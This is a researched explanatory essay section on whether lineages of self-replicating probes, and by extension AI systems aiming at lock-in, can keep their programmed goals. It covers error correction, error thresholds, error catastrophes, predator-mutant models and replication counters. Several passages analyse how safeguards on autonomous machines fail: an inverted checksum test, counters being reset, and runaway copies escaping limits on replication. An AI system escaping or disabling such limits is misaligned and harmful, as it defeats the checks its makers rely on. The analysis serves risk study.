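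For parts that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann calculated a malfunction rate of 2.7 per cent with bundles of 1,000 wires, 1.6 × 10^-10 with 10,000 and 2.8 × 10^-19 with 20,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to average one error in eight hours. If the malfunction rate keeps falling in the same way as wires are added, bundles of a little over 30,000 would give the same computer an average of one error in a trillion years, provided its tubes never wore out.

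If a computation has w operations and each fails with probability δ, the chance that any of them fails is at most wδ. Extra hardware reduces δ exponentially, so the redundancy per operation has to grow only in proportion to log w, and the total hardware grows roughly as w log w. Squaring the number of operations, from 10^15 to 10^30, only doubles the redundancy needed for each one. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued for this logarithmic factor and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made it rigorous. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) explains that the essential step is to alternate computation with correction, which keeps the error rate below a fixed bound however long the computation runs.

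All these methods need discrete values, such as zeros and ones, because a restoring stage must have definite levels to return values to. Forethought does not see this requirement as an obstacle, since almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers and a digital machine can imitate an analogue one to any desired precision. Error correction also uses energy, which matters more the longer a lineage lasts.

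### Neighbours as voters

Von Neumann's own replicator had no protection against errors. After his design with floating parts, he worked out a second as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) describes this second design as very unstable when noise changes the states of cells, and contrasts it with an automaton of Gács's that keeps regenerating its own organisation. The paper overstates the result when it says that Gács's automaton withstands any amount of noise, since his proof requires faults to be rare.

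Gács's automaton is extremely complicated, for a reason that is relevant to a chain of probes. Simpler error correction, in which each cell in a row adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, fails to protect information. Gács (2023) explains why in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*. Noise will occasionally produce a block of, for example, ten wrong cells in a row. Cells inside the block agree with one another, so the majority rule doesn't correct them, and the ends of the block move at random. The block may eventually vanish, but other blocks form in the meantime, and the row loses the information it stored.

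Probes spread along a line of stars would face a similar danger if each one checked its program only against its nearest neighbours, because a run of probes with the same error would pass one another's checks. It would be safer for every probe to carry its own redundant copies and use its neighbours as a backup. The shape of the network also matters. The mathematician Andrei Toom found simple rules that preserve information on a two-dimensional grid, where correct cells surround a block of errors.

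No finite machine can keep its program forever. Gács notes that a finite automaton always forgets its starting state if every kind of fault has some chance of happening, because enough faults eventually happen at once. In the automata known to resist noise, the time this takes appears to grow exponentially with size. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts Forethought's argument and writes that a digital ruler could preserve its control "without error in perpetuity". That is an overstatement, though control lasting a trillion years may still be worth worrying about. The group suggests deliberately adding errors to such a ruler, such as random noise in the numbers that make up its neural network, but concedes that this would also make it less competent.

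### What natural selection preserves

Living things have kept some instructions nearly unchanged for over a billion years. Cells wind their DNA around proteins that include histone H4, a chain of 102 amino acids. The lineages of peas and cattle separated more than a billion years ago, yet their versions of H4 differ at only two positions. Cells correct many copying errors, but H4 has stayed so constant because of selection. Almost any change to it harms the organism, so altered versions leave few descendants.

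The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how long a message selection can maintain in this way. Let L be the number of symbols in the message, u the chance that copying changes any one symbol, and s the number of times faster the faithful version reproduces than altered versions do. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The faithful version can hold its place only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, because otherwise the altered versions outgrow it. So selection can preserve the message only if

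L < ln(s) / u, approximately.

For a message of fixed length, this condition fails when u reaches ln(s)/L, which is called the error threshold. With s = 10 and one error per hundred symbols, the longest message that selection can maintain is about 230 symbols. This created a puzzle about the origin of life, because a molecule would have to be longer than that to encode a repair enzyme, but selection could not maintain such a long molecule without the enzyme. Engineers avoid this problem because they can install the repair system before the first copy leaves.

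A program of 10^15 bits with s = 10 would need an error rate below about 2 × 10^-15 per bit. Raising s to a million would relax this only sixfold. The 25-copy scheme achieves about 5 × 10^-30 per bit over a generation of a thousand years, which is far below Eigen's threshold. A lineage that relied on selection near the threshold would also have to discard most of its offspring. When s is 10, nine copies in ten are faulty at the threshold, which would be very wasteful if each copy is a starship.

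The most important case for the persistence of goals is s = 1, as when a change to von Neumann's unit D alters the mission but not the rate of reproduction. Then ln(s) and the error threshold are both zero, so selection will not preserve the mission at any error rate above zero. H4 has lasted because cells need it to live and reproduce, but even its gene has changed in many places where the change leaves the amino acid the same. A lineage can reliably keep a goal that has no bearing on reproduction only by correcting copying errors.

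### Faults that outvote the majority

The figure of 5 × 10^-9 holds only if errors are independent. If there were also a one-in-a-billion chance each year of an event that corrupted all 25 copies at once, the probability of it happening within a billion years would be 63 per cent. Extra copies in the same place would not reduce this probability. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant failure rate unrealistic, since failures may depend on a part's history, inputs and surroundings.

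Forethought gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and affects every bit in it. The machines can guard against this by keeping copies in many distant places and replacing each one as it is lost. Large accidents are easy to notice, whereas a single flipped bit might go undetected until the machine needed that bit. Distance protects well against meteors but much less against weaknesses that the copies share. If every site uses the same type of memory chip, and the chip has a defect that appears after 40 years, the sites could fail together even if they are light years apart. Using several kinds of hardware would help, and so would making the copies at different times. Nobody can calculate the chance of a shared failure that nobody has thought of, so the true risk is probably much greater than 5 × 10^-9.

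The repair program is also a shared weakness, and a particularly dangerous one, because it has permission to overwrite everything. Separate voters protect against random mistakes, but a bug common to all 25 could write the same wrong value into every copy in a single night. Designers could have different teams write different voters, limit how much any voter may change at once, and keep some copies that no voter can alter. But each precaution adds code that might contain its own mistakes.

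Error correction also preserves the makers' mistakes. Many computers keep time by counting the seconds since the start of 1970. Those that store the count as a signed 32-bit number will run out of room in January 2038. Newer ones use 64 bits, which will last about 292 billion years. A lineage meant to run for a trillion years would reach that limit less than a third of the way through, and every machine in it could fail at the same moment. Voting would not reveal the problem beforehand, because all the copies would match. If a random error fixed the clock in one copy, the next vote would undo the fix.

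## Rebuilding the machinery without decline

A probe with a perfect program could still fail if its tools became too inaccurate to carry the program out. Von Neumann's tape keeps damage to the parent out of the plan, but the parent's worn tools still cut the child's parts, and the child uses those parts to build the next machine. If the faults grow with each generation, replication eventually fails, a decline called an error catastrophe. (Biologists also use the name for a different process, the loss of genetic instructions above Eigen's error threshold.) Kowald points out that the decline can happen without any bit changing in the probe's computers, so error correction in the memory would not stop it.

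### Ribosomes that build ribosomes

The idea began in cell biology. A ribosome is a molecular machine that makes a protein by reading a copy of a gene and joining amino acids in the order it specifies. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so a cell's existing ribosomes make parts for its new ones. Orgel (1963), in *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis*, argued that errors could therefore compound. No ribosome is perfect, and one that contains a few wrong amino acids might make more mistakes, including some in the next ribosomes.

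Harley (1979), in *Aging, Protein Synthesis, and Mistranslation in Cultured Human Cells*, explains that Orgel's first equation made the errors grow exponentially however weak the feedback was. Orgel (1970), in a correction to *The maintenance of the accuracy of protein synthesis*, allowed for another outcome. The corrected rule amounts to

e(n + 1) = a + b e(n)

Here e(n) is the proportion of faulty parts in generation n, and a is the proportion that even a faultless machine would get wrong. The feedback, b, is the number of extra faults in the child for each fault in the parent. It can be below 1 because a badly faulty ribosome, like a broken lathe, may hardly work and so make few bad parts.

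If b is below 1, the faults settle at a/(1 − b). Suppose a faultless machine gets one part in a thousand wrong, so a = 0.001. With b = 0.5 the faults settle at 0.2 per cent, and with b = 0.9 at 1 per cent. With b = 1 they keep accumulating until every part is faulty after 1,000 generations. With b = 1.1 that takes only 49 generations, though the machine would have stopped working long before. Even if the faults settle, there may be too many for the machine to work. With b = 0.99 they settle at 10 per cent, and a starship with that many faulty parts might not fly.

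Hoffmann in 1974, and Kirkwood and Holliday in 1975, worked out more detailed models of protein synthesis. They found the same two outcomes: collapse if the ribosomes' accuracy is below a critical threshold, and a stable error level if it is above. Kowald notes that living cells normally operate above the threshold.

The simple rule keeps b constant, but faults may make one another worse. Adding a term for this might give

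e(n + 1) = 0.001 + 0.5 e(n) + 5 e(n)²

In a lineage that follows this rule and starts with few faults, the proportion of faults settles at about 0.2 per cent. If the proportion rises above 9.8 per cent, it keeps rising until the lineage fails. A radiation storm in flight, for example, could therefore damage one generation badly enough to start a decline in a design that had been stable for a million years. Other branches would survive, provided the same storm had not hit them.

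### The evidence from cells

Orgel's hypothesis, famous as a theory of ageing, predicts that old cells make more mistakes than young ones. Harley tested this on human skin and lung cells. He starved them of the amino acid histidine, which made their ribosomes insert wrong amino acids more often, then used a computer model to estimate the normal error rate from the results. It was about 1.1 mistakes per 10,000 histidine positions in both young and old cells. *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* reports that many experiments on a variety of organisms also found no increase in faulty proteins in aged cells.

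The question isn't fully settled. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration*, a review, maintains that these errors become more frequent with age, and describes a single mutation that makes ribosomes less accurate and reproduces many of the signs of ageing. But the mutation's effects would show that errors harm a body, not that they grow without limit down a line of descent. Harley cites experiments in which Gallant and Palmer induced a high level of errors in bacteria without causing a collapse, which is better evidence that b is below 1.

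Cells have been using ribosomes to build ribosomes for more than three billion years, so a self-replicating system can avoid an error catastrophe. It is less clear how much the ribosomes themselves contribute to this. Orgel thought that breaking down faulty proteins would not be enough, and suggested that selection among whole cells provided the rest of the protection. A colony of bacteria can replace half its members within an hour, but starships are too expensive to discard in that way.

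Cells also survive even though they make proteins far less accurately than they copy DNA. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives average error rates of about 1 in 10,000 for ribosomes and 1 in 100 million for DNA replication. A faulty protein does damage for as long as it lasts, but the cell makes its replacement from the gene rather than from the faulty one. Engineers could also tolerate many faulty parts, as long as those parts did not make the next generation's parts faulty too.

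### Kowald's declining probes

Kowald thinks that probes would be on the wrong side of the threshold. He illustrates what would follow with what he calls a toy model, since nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to build a realistic one. The functional status of generation n, meaning how well it works compared with the original, is

S(n) = q^n

where q is the quality that each replication preserves. The time needed to build the next probe is

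T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the status at which replication stops altogether and k sets the overall speed. He takes q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its function and the first replication takes 500 years. As before, the stars are 5 light years apart and each flight takes 500 years.

| Generation | Functional status | Years to replicate | Distance from home in light years |
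|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 500 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1,640 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 14,900 | 200 |
| 44 | 0.105 | 91,000 | 220 |
| 45 | 0.099 | never finishes | 225 |

The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 light years in another 114,000 years. They never get beyond about 225 light years, a distance that probes without the decline would cover in 45,000 years. Kowald concludes that the galaxy may contain many civilisations, each inside its own small sphere of probes, and that the Solar System is probably outside all of them.

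The model can't show that a decline would happen, because setting q below 1 assumes it. Every such value leads to collapse sooner or later, and Kowald acknowledges the objection. Suppose instead that

S(n) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75^n

The first generation again loses 5 per cent, but later losses shrink and the status levels off at 0.8. Replication then takes about 607 years and never gets slower. This lineage would cross the galaxy in about 22 million years, compared with 20 million for one that lost nothing. An engineer who measured only the 5 per cent loss in the first copy could not tell which lineage the copy belonged to.

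If losses did multiply as Kowald supposes, the probes could stay above his cut-off over the 20,000 generations of a galactic crossing only if each replication lost less than about one part in 8,700.

### Whether designers would accept the decline

Kowald grants that engineers could build a probe that avoids the error catastrophe, but argues that nobody would have a reason to, partly because the designers would die long before their probes reached distant stars. The longest-lived animals reach 100 to 200 years, and he estimates that a species that abolished ageing would live about 1,000 years on average before dying of disease or accident. He takes a few millennia as the upper limit on lifespan. Even with no decline, a lineage of probes needs 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. He also expects distant stars to pose less of a military threat and add less to science.

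Such designers would want fast replication, and accuracy takes time. Stricter checks reject more parts, and the probe has to build the checking equipment too. Very low accuracy also slows replication, because badly made tools work poorly. Kowald infers that replication is fastest at an accuracy between these extremes, below the level needed to avoid a catastrophe. The designers might choose slightly higher accuracy so that the probes reach further, but it would still be below that level.

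He describes this trade-off only qualitatively, and it does not guarantee that the fastest design lies below the threshold. His figures suggest how much extra building time designers should accept for accuracy. In the toy model, the declining lineage takes about 3,100 years to complete three generations. A lineage with no decline would keep pace if each replication took 530 years instead of 500, so designers who cared only about those three generations would accept at most 6 per cent more building time. Over 20 generations, the accurate lineage could take almost 950 years per replication and still reach 100 light years as soon as the declining one, so designers who cared about that distance should accept nearly double the building time.

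So the argument depends on designers being impatient. It applies only weakly to artificial designers, who could restore themselves from backups and have no natural lifespan, or to mortal designers who care what happens after they die. Anyone who builds successors so that a goal will outlast them already cares about this, so they have a reason to put resources into accuracy. A civilisation also has to design the accurate machine only once.

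Kowald's argument also requires every civilisation to make the same choice. If 500 civilisations each had a 1 per cent chance of building an accurate probe, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would build it, and one accurate lineage might be enough to fill the galaxy. He says that finite lifespans and finite resources apply to all civilisations. That is probably true of resources, but engineers that are machines need not have finite lifespans.

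### Measuring against fixed standards

How a machine measures its products has a large effect on b. Suppose each probe makes its child's ruler by copying its own, with a random error of one part in a million. After 20,000 generations, the ruler would typically be wrong by about 140 parts in a million, or 0.14 millimetres in a metre. If every error went the same way, it would be wrong by about 20 millimetres in a metre.

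People had this problem with the kilogram, which until 2019 was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the official copies drifted from it by around 50 micrograms. The kilogram is now defined using the Planck constant, a constant of nature. The metre is the distance that light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and the second is defined using a frequency of caesium atoms, which is the same everywhere. A probe could store these definitions in its program as numbers and use them to build new instruments in each generation. It would still make measurement errors, but it would not inherit its parent's errors, so b would be close to zero for length.

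Some instruments are also accurate without elaborate equipment. An unstabilised helium-neon laser emits light within a few parts in a million of its standard wavelength, because the neon atoms largely determine that wavelength. Crude tools can make more accurate ones. Machinists have long made flat plates without a flat reference by grinding three plates against one another in alternating pairs. Two plates can fit together perfectly if one is slightly hollow and the other bulges, but three can all fit one another only if they are flat.

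Inspection also helps. Suppose b is 1.1, which would normally lead to collapse, but the machine finds and replaces one faulty part in five. That reduces b to 0.88. If even a faultless machine would make one part in a thousand faulty before inspection, the share of faulty parts settles at about 0.7 per cent.

As Kowald points out, a probe must still build its own quality checkpoints. If inspection gets worse along with the tools, a lineage could decline too far to recover. Physical standards also cannot reveal a hidden crack, or an impurity that ruins a chip decades later. A machine has to test for those separately, preferably with instruments that work on different principles.

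Discrete parts would make it easier to rebuild the machinery without decline. A ribosome builds proteins from 20 amino acids, with nothing halfway between any two, so each position in the protein is either right or wrong. Modules that lock together in only one position give larger machines a similar advantage, because an arm that is slightly off still puts the part in the right place.

### Making every part

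All of this assumes that the lineage can make its own lasers, bearings and chips. The 1980 NASA study of lunar factories, as Freitas and Merkle recount, divided the problem of closure into whether a factory can make all its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. The team proposed comparing every component with what the factory could produce and adding a machine to fill each gap. But each new machine has parts of its own, which may create further gaps, so designers have to repeat the comparison until no gaps remain.

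Freitas and Merkle report that studies of space factories not meant to replicate put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers call the parts that such a factory can't make "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people must get from food. Likely examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Chips are especially awkward because they need so much equipment. A machine that makes them may weigh several tons but contain only a few ounces of chips.

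Even at 96 per cent, a lineage would eventually run out of the vitamin parts it cannot make. Suppose the first probe carries enough of them for 1,000 offspring. A single line of descent would run out after 1,000 generations. If every probe made two copies and divided its remaining stock between them, the supply would run out in the ninth generation. A machine also needs the precision instruments on the list to check its own work, so a lineage that could not replace them might lose accuracy well before it lost the ability to build.

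Designers could use fewer kinds of parts. *More Recent Developments* describes a proposal by Langford and colleagues for machines built from just thirteen basic types of part, though something still has to make those thirteen from ore. *The Next Evolution*, the final chapter of the same history, notes that even a machine that could make all its own parts would need to repair itself and clear away its waste.

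Freitas and Merkle see no fundamental obstacle to full closure. Their best evidence is that the factories of the United States can collectively make more factories. Critics have replied that this economy depends on people, whom factories don't make. Freitas and Merkle answer that people who no longer aged could run it indefinitely, and that a system which makes all its own equipment counts as self-replicating whoever controls it. That is fair for the equipment, but people also notice when a tool has drifted and work out why, and AI systems would have to take over that work. An institution governing a whole planet would start with an industry that already makes its own parts, whereas a probe would have to establish one with whatever it could land on a small moon, and nobody yet knows how small a complete industry can be.

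## Altered copies and limits on replication

Error correction and inspection can make altered copies very rare, but that alone does not establish the third premise of the persistence argument, because an altered machine can have descendants. If its descendants multiply faster than the unaltered machines, or destroy them, one mistake among billions of copies could determine what the whole lineage eventually does.

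Suppose 100 billion probes occupy the galaxy and build their own replacements every thousand years, and one of them has a fault that lets it leave 1 per cent more offspring than the rest. If the two kinds mixed freely, the ratio of altered to unaltered probes would grow by 1 per cent each generation, and the altered ones would make up half the population after about 2,500 generations, or 2.5 million years. The distances between stars would slow the spread but not prevent it. The first altered probe may easily be destroyed before it has many descendants, and the usual formula from population genetics gives it only about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting line. But the same kind of fault could occur many times over a billion years.

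A copying fault could speed up replication. Von Neumann's unit D, which carries the mission, takes time and metal to build, so a probe that left the survey telescopes out of its offspring would finish each one sooner. Selection therefore works against a mission that adds to building time, though it would not affect one that required no extra time or material.

### The fear of a technological cancer

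Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 reply to Tipler centred on runaway copies. As Wiley (2011) summarises in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they feared that a mutated probe might attack its makers' home world, or reproduce beyond every reasonable limit until its descendants had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes. They argued that a wise civilisation would foresee this and never build any, so the absence of probes would not show that humanity is alone. According to a digest in Science Frontiers, some readers of *Physics Today* had raised a milder worry in reply to Tipler in 1982, suggesting that radiation in space could alter the machines' programs and memories, and with them their objectives.

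Part of the dispute was about how fast the probes would replicate. Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler did, as Centauri Dreams recounts, and on their figures the probes should by now have consumed a large part of the galaxy's raw material.

An obvious weakness of their claim that everyone would refrain is that it has to hold for every civilisation. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, adds that civilisations are seldom united, and that with advanced enough technology a few individuals could launch a fleet against everyone else's wishes. This is a good reason to doubt that fear explains the missing probes, but it doesn't affect whether the fear is justified, which is what matters for the third premise.

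Tipler had already conceded the danger in his original paper. According to Wiley, he answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so deep that any mutated machine would never function. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a number calculated from the whole program, might be enough. Before doing anything else, a new probe could calculate its checksum, compare it with the value its makers chose, and shut down if the two differed. With a 64-bit checksum, a random alteration has about one chance in 2 × 10^19 of going undetected.

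The comparison is the weak point. On the processors in most personal computers, the instruction "jump if equal" differs by a single bit from "jump if not equal". If that bit flips, a test that rejects altered programs can become one that rejects faithful programs. Because the flip also alters the program, its checksum no longer matches, so the probe passes its own inverted test. Its descendants would pass too, whatever further changes they picked up. Running several tests on separate hardware would be safer, as would having the parent also test the child, because the parent's test is still sound.

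### Probes compared with cells

Wiley thinks mutation is a small risk, partly based on a comparison with the human body. Exploring the galaxy takes about 10^11 replications, roughly one for each star. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never have a malignant tumour. He argues that even without help from engineers, the risk of a cancer among the probes should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's.

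But about two in five people in rich countries get cancer during their lives, so Wiley's ratio gives about one chance in 250,000 of a runaway lineage during the exploration. That risk is small, but it would grow if the probes kept replicating afterwards. If 10^11 probes replaced themselves every thousand years for a billion years, they would carry out 10^17 replications, as many as the cell divisions in ten human lives. The chance that ten people would all avoid cancer is about 0.6 per cent, so by the same analogy the probes would have about that chance of avoiding a runaway lineage.

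Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call the comparison incorrect because a probe probably has many components that each correspond to a cell, as well as complicated software. A rough count of the information copied supports their objection. A human cell copies about 1.3 × 10^10 bits of DNA when it divides, so a lifetime of divisions copies about 10^26 bits. If a probe's program is 10^15 bits, as in the example of the 25 copies, then 10^11 replications also copy 10^26 bits, which eliminates Wiley's factor of 100,000.

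A tumour nearly always dies with its host, but a runaway lineage of probes would not depend on any one body. It would be more like a venereal tumour of dogs, an exception that passes between animals as living cells during mating and has outlived the dog in which it arose by thousands of years.

None of this makes runaway probes likely. Wiley's better argument is that engineered copying can be far more accurate than a cell's. If a lineage repairs its program as reliably as the 25-copy scheme would, random copying errors will almost never produce a mutant for selection to favour, and the comparison with cells is unnecessary. But selection could magnify any shared fault or repair bug that got past the scheme.

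Wiley also suspects his opponents of what he calls biological bias, a habit of imagining advanced machines as less capable than people. He writes that if we can't imagine brilliant and wise human explorers turning into a cancer, we shouldn't fear it from probes that are at least as intelligent and would notice if one of their offspring were badly abnormal. Such monitoring would probably help against serious faults, but less against a slight preference for building quickly, which a parent might not regard as a fault.

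### Whether predators could catch the front

An altered lineage could also displace the faithful one by consuming it. In 2005, the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutants would stop exploring and prey on other probes. They expected these predators, perhaps in a food web, to cut the exploration short. Forgan thinks that cannibalising another probe is likely to be the most energy-efficient way to make a copy. This is plausible because a finished probe contains refined metal and working chips, which are among the hardest things to make from rock.

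Wiley replies that predators on Earth can limit their prey only because they can catch them. Animals rest, sleep and wander, whereas probes fly away from home at full speed. One probe could hardly chase down another between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. A predator could attack while its prey stopped to replicate, but it would have to stop to replicate too. A predator that stopped less often might overtake some prey, but only in one direction, while the rest kept spreading in all the others.

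So a predator that arose east of the home star would not catch the probes heading west before they reached the edge of the galaxy. It might leave what Wiley calls a predator shadow, an unexplored region beyond the place where it arose. He accepts that predators arising at enough separate points could enclose the whole expansion, but he thinks the necessary mutations would be too rare.

His reply seems right for the first expansion, but the persistence argument covers a much longer period. On Kowald's figures, the crossing takes about 20 million years, which is 2 per cent of a billion years. After that, the faithful probes have no unexplored regions left to escape into. Wiley concedes that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey in a finite galaxy. Nicholson and Forgan point out that probes left behind in explored regions would be exposed to attack.

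The front's speed also does not protect it against an altered probe built there. Suppose such a probe leaves out the survey telescopes and builds each copy in 450 years instead of 500. With 500 years of flight between stars, its line advances about 5 per cent faster than its neighbours and gains a million years on them over the whole crossing. If probes skip stars that already have a probe, its descendants will claim most of the stars ahead without having to catch up with other probes.

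### Two models of predators and prey

Forgan tested Chyba and Hand's idea with equations that biologists use for foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of prey probes at a star and P the number of predators there, both in thousands. Leaving aside travel between stars, his rules are

rate of change of R = b R (1 − R/K) − d R P

rate of change of P = e R P − m P

The prey multiply at rate b until their number approaches K, the most the star can support. When predators meet prey, prey die at a rate set by d and predators multiply at a rate set by e. Predators die at rate m.

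He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought suitable for life, joined them into a network, and started both predators and prey at one star. Each star could support 20,000 prey. Without that limit, the numbers at a single star rose and fell forever in a cycle of 8.6 million years, but the limit made the cycles die away. For the values he used, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Predation therefore removes 95 per cent of the prey a star could support, but the rest can persist indefinitely.

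The full network behaved much like the single star. When Forgan made travel between stars extremely rare, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but it ended with similar totals. When growth rates differed from star to star, the totals kept oscillating. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, so he concluded that predators can't explain why nobody has seen a probe.

His assumptions favoured the faithful probes, which makes their apparent success less reassuring. The predators in the model eat only prey, so they starve when prey become scarce, and the prey then recover. Both kinds exist from the start, and neither changes.

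Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed the predators' diet. Foxes cannot live on grass, but a probe that has begun to eat other probes can presumably still mine asteroids, since a mutation is unlikely to remove that ability at the same moment. With x for the original probes and y for the mutants, their rules are

rate of change of x = αx − βxy − Bx

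rate of change of y = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the originals' growth rate, β and δ describe predation, γ is the mutants' death rate, and B is the rate at which originals turn into mutants. The new term, Ay, is the mutants' growth from ordinary materials. If A is greater than γ, the mutants increase even without prey. Once y exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals die faster than they multiply, and because y never falls, they go extinct. Chen and colleagues found that this happens even if B is zero after the first mutation.

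The mutants can take over even if they are worse at mining. In the main example, α is 1, A is 0.95, γ is 0.2 and B is 0.01, so on ordinary materials the originals grow at 0.99 and the mutants at only 0.75. Predation still lets the mutants take over completely, whereas without it they would settle at about 4 per cent of all probes.

Both studies set out to explain the apparent absence of alien probes, and for that purpose it does not matter whether the original probes or the mutants survive. Chen and colleagues conclude that mutants would spread through the galaxy about as well as the originals, so probes should still be everywhere. The third premise, however, does depend on which kind survives, and in their model the machines persist without their original program.

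Their model leaves out the probes' locations, so every mutant can reach every original, as if they all shared one asteroid belt. It also assumes that the originals never defend themselves. In a real galaxy, mutants would have to replace the originals star by star, and well-armed originals might stop them. But the model's change to Forgan's equations is hard to fault, and it reverses his result for the original probes.

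### Parasites in Tierra

Self-copying software has evolved parasites, though nobody has observed physical replicators evolving predators. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held a population of self-copying programs. He started it with one 80-instruction program that measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself there and set the copy running. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted old programs and those that had made many errors.

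Before long, parasitic programs of 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead, since a program in Tierra could read and execute another's code but not overwrite it. They took less time to copy because they were shorter. When they became too common, they ran short of hosts and their numbers fell. Hosts that resisted them evolved later, as did programs that captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. All of these programs descended from the one that Ray had written.

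The parasites arose by losing something, so an altered copy doesn't need an unlikely new ability to do well. It may only need to stop spending resources on an ability it already has, like the probe that leaves out its telescopes.

Tierra is evidence of what selection does with altered copies that still work, but not of how often such copies would arise. Ray wanted evolution, so he had the system flip bits at random and make mistakes in copying. He also designed its instructions so that programs would often still work after small changes, because ordinary computer code usually breaks when changed. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expects most mutations in probes to cause complete failure too. And a program of 80 instructions is so short that a few changes can turn it into something quite different.

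### Counting generations

Designers could also limit how often a machine may copy itself. Some limits might arise without being designed. Freitas and Merkle note that a replicator may wear out after making a certain number of copies, or its owners may put it to other work once there are enough. Near Earth, a designer could make the machines depend on an ingredient that only a central supplier provides, and withhold it if they got out of control, but this wouldn't be practical for a probe at another star because deliveries would take too long.

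Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, the caps lose 50 to 200 DNA letters at each division, and after about 50 divisions they are too short for the cell to divide again. Ellery's version is a row of blank memory cells leading into the machine's program. To make a copy, the machine carries out four steps:

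1. It physically removes one blank cell from its own row.
2. A second counter checks how many offspring it has made in this generation, with a normal maximum of two.
3. It builds empty memory for the child, with a row as short as its own now is.
4. It copies the program across.

Copying stops when the row is used up. Ellery prefers removing an actual cell from the row to lowering a stored number because the removal is harder to undo by accident. The parent's row has to shrink as well as the child's because the parent machine survives replication, unlike a biological cell, which divides into two daughters. If the parent's row weren't shortened, it could keep producing first-generation offspring forever.

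The child also has to inherit the counter's length from its parent's body. If the plan on von Neumann's tape specified a full row, every child would restart the count. So the counter is one of the few parts that a lineage can't restore from its instructions, and an error in its length passes to the offspring.

If each machine produces two offspring and survives, the population triples every generation. Thirteen generations give about 1.6 million machines. Ellery calculates that 24 generations give 424 billion, enough for every star in the galaxy, and argues that predators are unlikely to evolve in so few generations.

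Twenty-four generations would produce the right number of machines, but would not spread them across the galaxy. Ellery assumes each probe flies for about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, covering 10 light years. After 24 such flights, the probes would be at most 240 light years from home. At the density he gives, that region contains roughly 230,000 stars. Crossing 100,000 light years in 24 flights would require an average flight of more than 4,000 light years, lasting some 40,000 years. With flights of 10 light years, the crossing takes 10,000 generations, so there are many more opportunities for altered copies to appear.

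A counter that allows 24 generations also ends the lineage after that many. One that allows a billion would let the lineage last a trillion years, at a thousand years per generation, but would not restrain growth, because fewer than 40 doublings are enough to fill the galaxy. The body avoids this problem with telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Most cancers switch on the same enzyme, and another 10 to 15 per cent lengthen their caps by copying DNA from one cap to another. A machine lineage that could reset its counters would likewise contain the equipment that a runaway copy needed to keep replicating.

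A rule based on crowding would fit better. Probes might build a new machine only to replace a failed one or to occupy an empty star. Bacteria do something similar, as a biologist pointed out in a comment on the Centauri Dreams article. They release chemicals that build up as their numbers grow, and the colony adjusts its growth rate in response. Such a rule could operate indefinitely without a reset. But a probe that stopped responding to its neighbours' signals could fill the space they had left empty without competition.

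### When one copy loses its limit

Any limit on reproduction gives an enormous advantage to a machine that escapes it, because that machine has no competition once the others have stopped copying. The 1 per cent advantage in the earlier example took 2.5 million years to matter. The chance of producing a machine that escapes the limit must be below about 2 × 10^-14 at each replication to keep the total chance below 1 per cent over 424 billion replications.

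Ellery recognises the danger and compares a failure of the counter to cancer. He is particularly concerned about the second counter, which lets a machine have two offspring in each generation, because it adds another mechanism that can fail. He proposes adding more layers of protection. If a machine began a third copy in the same generation, a stored virus would rewrite the connections in its artificial brain so that the brain could do nothing but reproduce its own settings. He considered setting all the connections to zero instead, but worried that stray metal filaments might grow across the gaps and restore some of them.

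Extra safeguards help much more if something repairs them. Suppose a machine has three independent safeguards, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing at any replication. If the parent tests all three in every child and rebuilds any that has failed, a runaway happens only if all three fail at once, which has a chance of 10^-15. Over 20,000 generations in a single line, that chance rises to 2 × 10^-11. If nobody tests them, a child can inherit one broken safeguard without any visible effect, and a distant descendant can lose the next. After 20,000 generations, each safeguard has an 18 per cent chance of having failed, and the chance that all three have failed is about 0.6 per cent. Many cancers develop in much the same way, through a series of mutations that each disable a different control.

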